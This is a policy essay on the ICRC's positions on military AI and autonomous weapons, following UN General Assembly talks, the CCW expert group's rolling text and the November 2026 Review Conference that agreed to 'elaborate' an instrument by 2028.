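The ICRC is also concerned about AI in cyber and information operations. AI can find weaknesses in software, develop ways to exploit them and carry out an attack without an operator. The ICRC fears that such attacks will spread to civilian infrastructure or escalate a conflict out of control. Generative AI produces false text, sound and video that can encourage violence, keep people from essential services or disrupt aid work.

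The ICRC is less definite about what it wants for increasingly autonomous cyber tools. It asked states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against these tools or whether the tools need further limits. It repeated the question in *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement of 22 July 2026 to a new UN forum on information and communications technologies.

One reason for the caution may be that states do not yet agree on what existing law protects. Most cyber operations in today's wars disable computers, interrupt services or delete data without physically damaging anything. In its working paper *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025), the ICRC rejects the view that IHL protects civilian objects only against physical damage. The ICRC wrote that states will have to develop additional rules if these newer harms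 remain unaddressed.

### One model, three uses

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an AI model to rank what it finds in images. A hospital uses it to sort chest scans so doctors see the most urgent cases first. An army buys the same model, retrains it on drone footage and uses it to rank vehicles and people by how likely they are to be lawful targets. An officer checks each entry and decides whether to attack. A year later, the army connects the ranking to a loitering munition, which attacks the top entry without further human involvement.

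The hospital's use of AI belongs to general AI governance. National health regulators deal with it, and at the UN it falls under the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/239 does not cover it.

The target-ranking tool falls under the General Assembly process on military AI. The CCW's expert group does not regulate it as an autonomous weapon, because an officer chooses the target.

The munition falls under the CCW's expert group and the General Assembly's separate resolutions on autonomous weapons. The ICRC would want it banned because its targets include people.

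The army's two uses are less distinct than they appear. If the officer approves 300 entries an hour, those approvals might not count as intervention under the ICRC's 2024 test of material human input. The tool and the weapons it directs might then already form an autonomous weapon before anyone connects the munition.

This is a good reason for the ICRC's April 2025 position that binding limits on autonomous weapons should form part of the wider talks on military AI, so that no gap opens between the two, while the CCW group continues its work. The General Assembly had asked for a focus on subjects other than autonomous weapons, so the ICRC was in effect declining to keep the two apart.

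If the wider talks left autonomous weapons to the CCW and the CCW then produced nothing, states could end up with rules for other military AI, such as ranking tools, but none for autonomous weapons. That risk remained in November 2026, when the CCW's parties agreed to more talks but left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

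Another risk of the plan, which the ICRC does not discuss, is that a government that dislikes a treaty could offer voluntary principles on "responsible" military AI instead. Many proposals in the wider talks are voluntary. The ICRC insists on the word "binding", but this guards against the risk only if states insist on it too.

### Three days in Geneva

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a report of 5 June 2025, summarises the replies. It reproduces those of 31 states and the European Union, but none from the United States. Some governments wanted a binding framework and others saw no need for new law. They also disagreed about the forum. Some thought the CCW's expert group was the best place to discuss all military AI, while others objected that its mandate was too narrow and that not every state belongs to the CCW. Several wanted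 a new process, such as a working group open to every state.

Guterres sided with those who wanted something new, recommending that states take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process". In its working paper for the First Committee's 2025 session, the ICRC likewise urged "structured discussions" on military AI in the General Assembly and other relevant forums.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. As quoted by UNODA, the resolution provided for a three-day informal meeting in Geneva and a factual summary for the First Committee, but did not task anyone with drafting rules.

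The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) notes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces had already used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States did not attend, and Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field took no active part, so delegates heard little from those with the most experience of using and selling these systems.

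The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' agenda for the *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists ICRC legal adviser Heidi Kandiel as a speaker on how armies deploy and use AI. That session covered decision support and the use of force together, much as the ICRC had asked. The agenda set aside a single hour for existing and proposed rules.

Participants' ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. The ICRC's position lies between these, since it wants binding law for autonomous weapons but would accept guidance for much other military AI. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that they should keep talking, and left the next step to the General Assembly session that began in September.

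Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, saw the exchanges as a possible route to a single forum for military AI and related issues. They expected this to be hard because many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. One of these initiatives is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI held outside the UN. Only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations at its 2026 meeting in Spain, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

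A single forum would address the ICRC's concern about gaps and give small delegations fewer meetings to follow. But it could give opponents of a treaty a reason to wind down the CCW's work before anything replaced it. The ICRC has asked states to use every available channel for autonomous weapons, which suggests it cares more about consistent rules than about negotiating them in a single forum.

### The complaint about human rights

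Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, lawyers from the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, attended the discussions in Geneva. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026), they objected that delegates treated military AI as a separate domain, although it often relies on the same companies and general-purpose models as civilian AI. Delegates talked mostly about IHL and said little about human rights law or corporate responsibility.

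The three lawyers' main example was data. A target-ranking tool may depend on face recognition, records of people's movements and other products of mass surveillance. Delegates largely took such data as given. The lawyers replied that a state needs a legal basis to collect it, and that the rights to privacy and non-discrimination apply whether or not anyone later uses the system in a war. Privacy International told delegates in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law applies in war as well as peace.

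The criticism partly applies to the ICRC. In its annex, the ICRC calls for "ethically sourced" datasets, an ethical standard where the critics want a legal one. It also asks armies to gather data on civilians' presence, movements and behaviour, because planners cannot spare people they do not know about. The same data could help an army build a target list or monitor a population after the war. The ICRC's emphasis is understandable because it specialises in IHL, but the recommendation would be stronger with limits on who may keep the data and for how long.

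### General AI governance

Military AI governance concerns what armed forces may do with AI, while general AI governance concerns its use in the rest of society, including hospitals, schools and businesses. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two institutions for general AI governance through resolution 79/325, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

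The Dialogue's first meeting, in July 2026, was devoted to civilian applications, according to Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement that sent an observer. Military and security questions still came up, although the delegates had not come to negotiate on them. Guterres said that the same technologies increasingly shape military affairs and again called for action on autonomous weapons. The scientific panel's first assessment listed the growing use of AI in security-related applications among cross-border challenges.

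Joris and colleagues want talks on military AI to build on what states have already agreed about AI in general, such as principles of transparency, accountability and oversight. That would save time and make it harder for companies to follow a lower standard for an army than for a hospital. But states also disagree about general AI governance. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over US and EU objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The resolution on military AI had won 167 votes a year earlier, though it was a much more modest step.

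The ICRC takes no position on the Global Dialogue, the scientific panel or the REAIM summits in its April 2025 submission or on its question-and-answer page. In the submission, it cites the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement, but only for the promise to keep assessing the risks of military AI. It does not comment on the Global Digital Compact, which is annexed to the Pact and covers civilian AI.

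The ICRC says it meets technology companies to explain international humanitarian law (IHL) and discuss how they can design AI that supports compliance and reduces harm to civilians. It encourages them to assess how armies might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations. In June 2025 it ran a booth among defence contractors at an AI conference in Washington, where its legal adviser Jonathan Horowitz told visitors that technology on a battlefield "is going to have consequences", according to *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder* (Combs, 2025).

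The ICRC also warns technology companies about their own safety. These companies and their staff are normally civilian, and international humanitarian law protects them from attack. But a company's property can become a military objective because of how an army uses it. If a company analyses a hospital's scans and ranks an army's targets in the same data centre, an enemy might lawfully attack the building, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions, and the hospital would lose its system too. In July 2026 the ICRC asked states to agree on practical ways to protect civilian data centres when armed forces use them.

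## The attempt to open treaty negotiations in Geneva, late 2025 to November 2026

As the General Assembly opened its talks on military AI, the CCW's expert group was nearing the end of its mandate, which expired in 2026. The group's task, as the UN (2025) restated it for the parties' annual meeting, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The Seventh Review Conference would decide in November 2026 what came next.

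This timetable changed what the ICRC asked for. In 2025 it had said that any forum would be acceptable. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an ICRC advocacy paper of June 2026, asked states to strengthen the expert group's draft, reaffirm the urgency of negotiations (including through a First Committee resolution), and use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new CCW protocol.

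One of the three requests was for a resolution in New York, so the ICRC was still open to other forums. But the CCW had a detailed draft and a date for a decision. Naming a specific meeting also made it harder for governments to endorse a treaty only in principle.

### The rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft as the talks went on. The 18 December version, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with a warning that no part of it had consensus until all of it did. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

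The ICRC's own definition does not include the words "lethal" or "identify". On a strict reading, a pressure mine does not identify a target, so adding that verb may exclude weapons that provide much of the ICRC's evidence of harm. The ICRC may have accepted the wording because separate treaties already cover mines.

The draft followed the two-tier approach that the ICRC had proposed in 2021, with bans on some weapons and limits on the rest. It required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that states could still use, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Under this wording, the control required can vary with the circumstances. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone flying near a village.

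Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. Just over 40 states backed it when the group's first session of 2026 opened, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). By the end of the week more than 70 did, partly because a group of African states had joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. That is slightly more than half of the 128 parties and enough to win a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority has no formal effect. In den Bosch himself expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

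### Is existing law enough?

The United States, Russia and some other military powers say that states do not need new binding rules because existing law already covers these weapons. The argument has some merit, since the general rules on indiscriminate weapons, attacks and legal reviews apply whatever technology a weapon uses.

The ICRC concedes much of this. In its legal position paper on autonomous weapons, first issued in October 2025 and later revised, the ICRC wrote that its recommendations are grounded in existing law. It also wrote that a rigorous national review should already lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC wants, so a sceptic can fairly ask what a treaty would add.

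The ICRC's main answer is that states read the same rules differently, sometimes on basic points. For instance, the law regulates "attacks", but states and lawyers disagree about what counts as one when a weapon can strike several times. The attack might begin when someone activates the weapon or only when its sensors find a target. The whole flight might count as one attack, or each strike as a separate one.

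Suppose a commander launches a weapon that can destroy six tanks scattered across a district. Five stand in empty fields and the sixth is parked beside a block of flats. If the whole flight counts as one attack, the commander might weigh the value of destroying all six tanks against the deaths in the flats. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the strike on the sixth tank must be proportionate on its own, and it may well not be.

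The ICRC considers each strike an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment at which a person can make the legal judgement. It allows a commander to consider strikes together when they serve one concerted operation, such as an assault on an air-defence system. This reading is sensible, but no treaty on autonomous weapons obliges governments to accept it.

The ICRC also holds that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If an army could have used a slower weapon that left time to cancel the strike, it cannot excuse a failure to intervene by pointing to the speed of the weapon it chose, and the law may require the slower one. An army that bought autonomous weapons for their speed has a reason to interpret the duty more loosely.

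National reviews cannot settle such disagreements, because each government applies its own interpretation. They are also harder to carry out for software that changes. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again whenever machine learning alters how it selects or engages targets. If the software keeps learning in the field, the army may be using a weapon that differs from the one the state approved.

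The ICRC also argues that weapons treaties have often gone beyond the general rules. States can ban a weapon without proving that every use of it is illegal. They can weigh its military value against its dangers, and they have often protected people more strictly than objects. The ICRC's examples include the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the CCW protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. It notes that bans of this kind left armies free to develop anti-vehicle mines, lasers for use against equipment and armour-piercing explosives. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons could likewise still allow radar-hunting drones.

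A specific ban would remove doubt about whether some uses of swarms are already illegal. For example, IHL forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC says that sending out a swarm that cannot recognise soldiers who are surrendering or unconscious "may" violate this rule, depending on the circumstances.

The ICRC has the stronger argument on legal clarity. Its case is weaker on how to achieve that clarity, because governments that benefit from loose rules must consent to tighter ones. Its appeal to history is also weaker than it looks. The ICRC says the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers succeeded because they came before armies had fielded the weapons, but its June paper describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

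The point about timing is strongest for weapons that target people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. In November, according to the Associated Press, activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflicts. Both statements could be true, since a drone may pick out vehicles rather than people, but there is probably little time left for an early ban.

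### What the ICRC found missing

In July 2026 the expert group had a draft report that set out possible elements of an instrument in 22 paragraphs. The next month, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and said that the group had fulfilled its mandate.

It asked states to keep four parts of the draft in particular:

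- **The definition.** The ICRC wanted no narrowing, because every later provision depends on it.
- **The prohibitions.** The most important one barred the use of weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.
- **Human judgement and control.** The draft listed specific measures, and the ICRC warned against losing that detail.
- **Requirements over a weapon's life.** These included tests in realistic and varied conditions. A weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets would have to be adequately predictable and reliable.

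The prohibition on uncontrollable effects covers much of what the ICRC means by an unpredictable autonomous weapon. But the ICRC described this prohibition as a ban on use, whereas its 2024 treaty draft would also have banned developing, producing and transferring such weapons.

The draft did not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, so the ICRC proposed a new paragraph prohibiting their development and use, with the definition from its 2024 treaty draft. It cited the danger to civilians and wounded soldiers, and warned that the weapons could spread beyond the battlefield. Police might use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

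The draft also lacked a rule confining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. The May and December 2025 versions of the rolling text had contained one, but it had been removed by summer 2026. The ICRC asked states to restore it. It said the two omissions "significantly undermine" the draft, and it wanted a text that did more than restate existing law.

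So the ICRC endorsed as a starting point a draft that lacked one of the two bans and one of the main limits it had proposed, hoping that states could add them once negotiations began. That was reasonable, since the draft's wide support made it more useful than a perfect draft that no state supported. But negotiations in the CCW would also run by consensus, so any state that had opposed these provisions in the expert group could block them.

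The working paper also asked the Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, which amounted to accepting that no treaty would exist by the end of 2026.

According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch told the conference's preparatory committee that the expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. What survived in the report is disputed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described it as heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

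### The second joint appeal

On 25 August, ten days before the group adopted its report, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric issued a new appeal. They wrote that their concerns had not changed since 2023 but the risks had grown. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously.

The 2023 appeal had set a deadline but named no forum. In the new appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called the Review Conference "the clearest path available" for a decision to negotiate, and the expert group's work "the ideal basis". They wanted negotiations to begin at once but set no date for finishing them.

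The two leaders also said less about what a treaty should contain. In 2023 they had described which weapons to ban and had condemned weapons controlled by machine learning. In 2026 they asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without listing them, probably because a detailed draft now existed and the immediate task was to get governments to negotiate on it. They added a new argument, that states could not stay passive when scientists and engineers building the technology were themselves calling for limits.

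In the appeal, the ICRC favoured Geneva as the "clearest" option but did not rule out other forums. It also credited the General Assembly with important groundwork.

### From New York to Geneva

On 14 October, Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026). The next day, the ICRC published *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calling on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons.

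The committee then approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, reportedly with 163 votes in favour. If that count is right, support had held up since the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which received 166 votes, while the war in Ukraine made drones central to how armies fight. But a single objection could still block negotiations in Geneva, whatever the majority in New York.

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Much of the bargaining took place in private.

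Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Delegates discussed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC warned that states had to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

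The United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules on a short timetable. Reports on the conference did not describe European governments as a single bloc, though three of the seven sponsors belonged to the European Union.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold followed the text through the last two days. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

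The choice between "protocol" and "instrument" mattered because a protocol to the CCW is a treaty that binds the states that join it. An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

Delegates also argued over what the text would do. One version of the mandate said that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary". This continued the old dispute about whether existing law suffices. Opponents could have used this wording to object to every proposed ban as unnecessary.

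On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. During the night this became simply a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. By about two in the morning that presumption had been removed, and the text referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying its legal force.

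Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both terms had been removed. The conference ended after four o'clock on Saturday 21 November.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. They will meet in March 2027 and again in August and September.

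A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still lead to a treaty. The General Assembly used the word in 2019 in resolution 74/247, which set up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But that resolution specified from the start that the result would be a convention, while the CCW mandate uses "elaborate" without specifying one.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but his account of the final hours is mainly about Russia. The states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions, hoping to keep both powers' support. They could have refused and let the conference end without a mandate. That would have made the failure clearer and strengthened the case for leaving the CCW, but it would also have left the draft without a forum. One diplomat from their side told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing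 but could have been much worse".

### Progress or failure

Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver concrete results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also spoke of a "significant achievement". But the Associated Press reported that she acknowledged a "glass half full or half empty" and recalled Guterres's hopes for a binding deal that year.

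The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It renewed its call for legally binding rules.

Comparing the new mandate with the old one gives some support to Thoeni and Nakamitsu's view. For three years the expert group could only formulate elements of an instrument. The parties have now committed to producing the instrument itself by a set date, and a binding protocol remains possible.

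The result is poor compared with what the ICRC had asked for. The mandate does not mention negotiations, a protocol or any prohibition. The parties postponed the question that had divided them for a decade, which was whether to make new law. Any one of them can still block the text in 2028 or accept it only as guidance. On substance, the ICRC's judgement seems sounder, because the opponents of a treaty gave up very little.

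Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should at least be prepared to consider doing so.

On 24 November, three days after the conference, the ICRC's president addressed the UN Security Council. The Council does not negotiate weapons treaties, and Russia and the United States can each veto its decisions. But the ICRC (2026) said there that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". This principle is broader than the argument in Geneva, because it would apply to an officer approving a computer's list of targets as well as to a drone that chooses its own targets.
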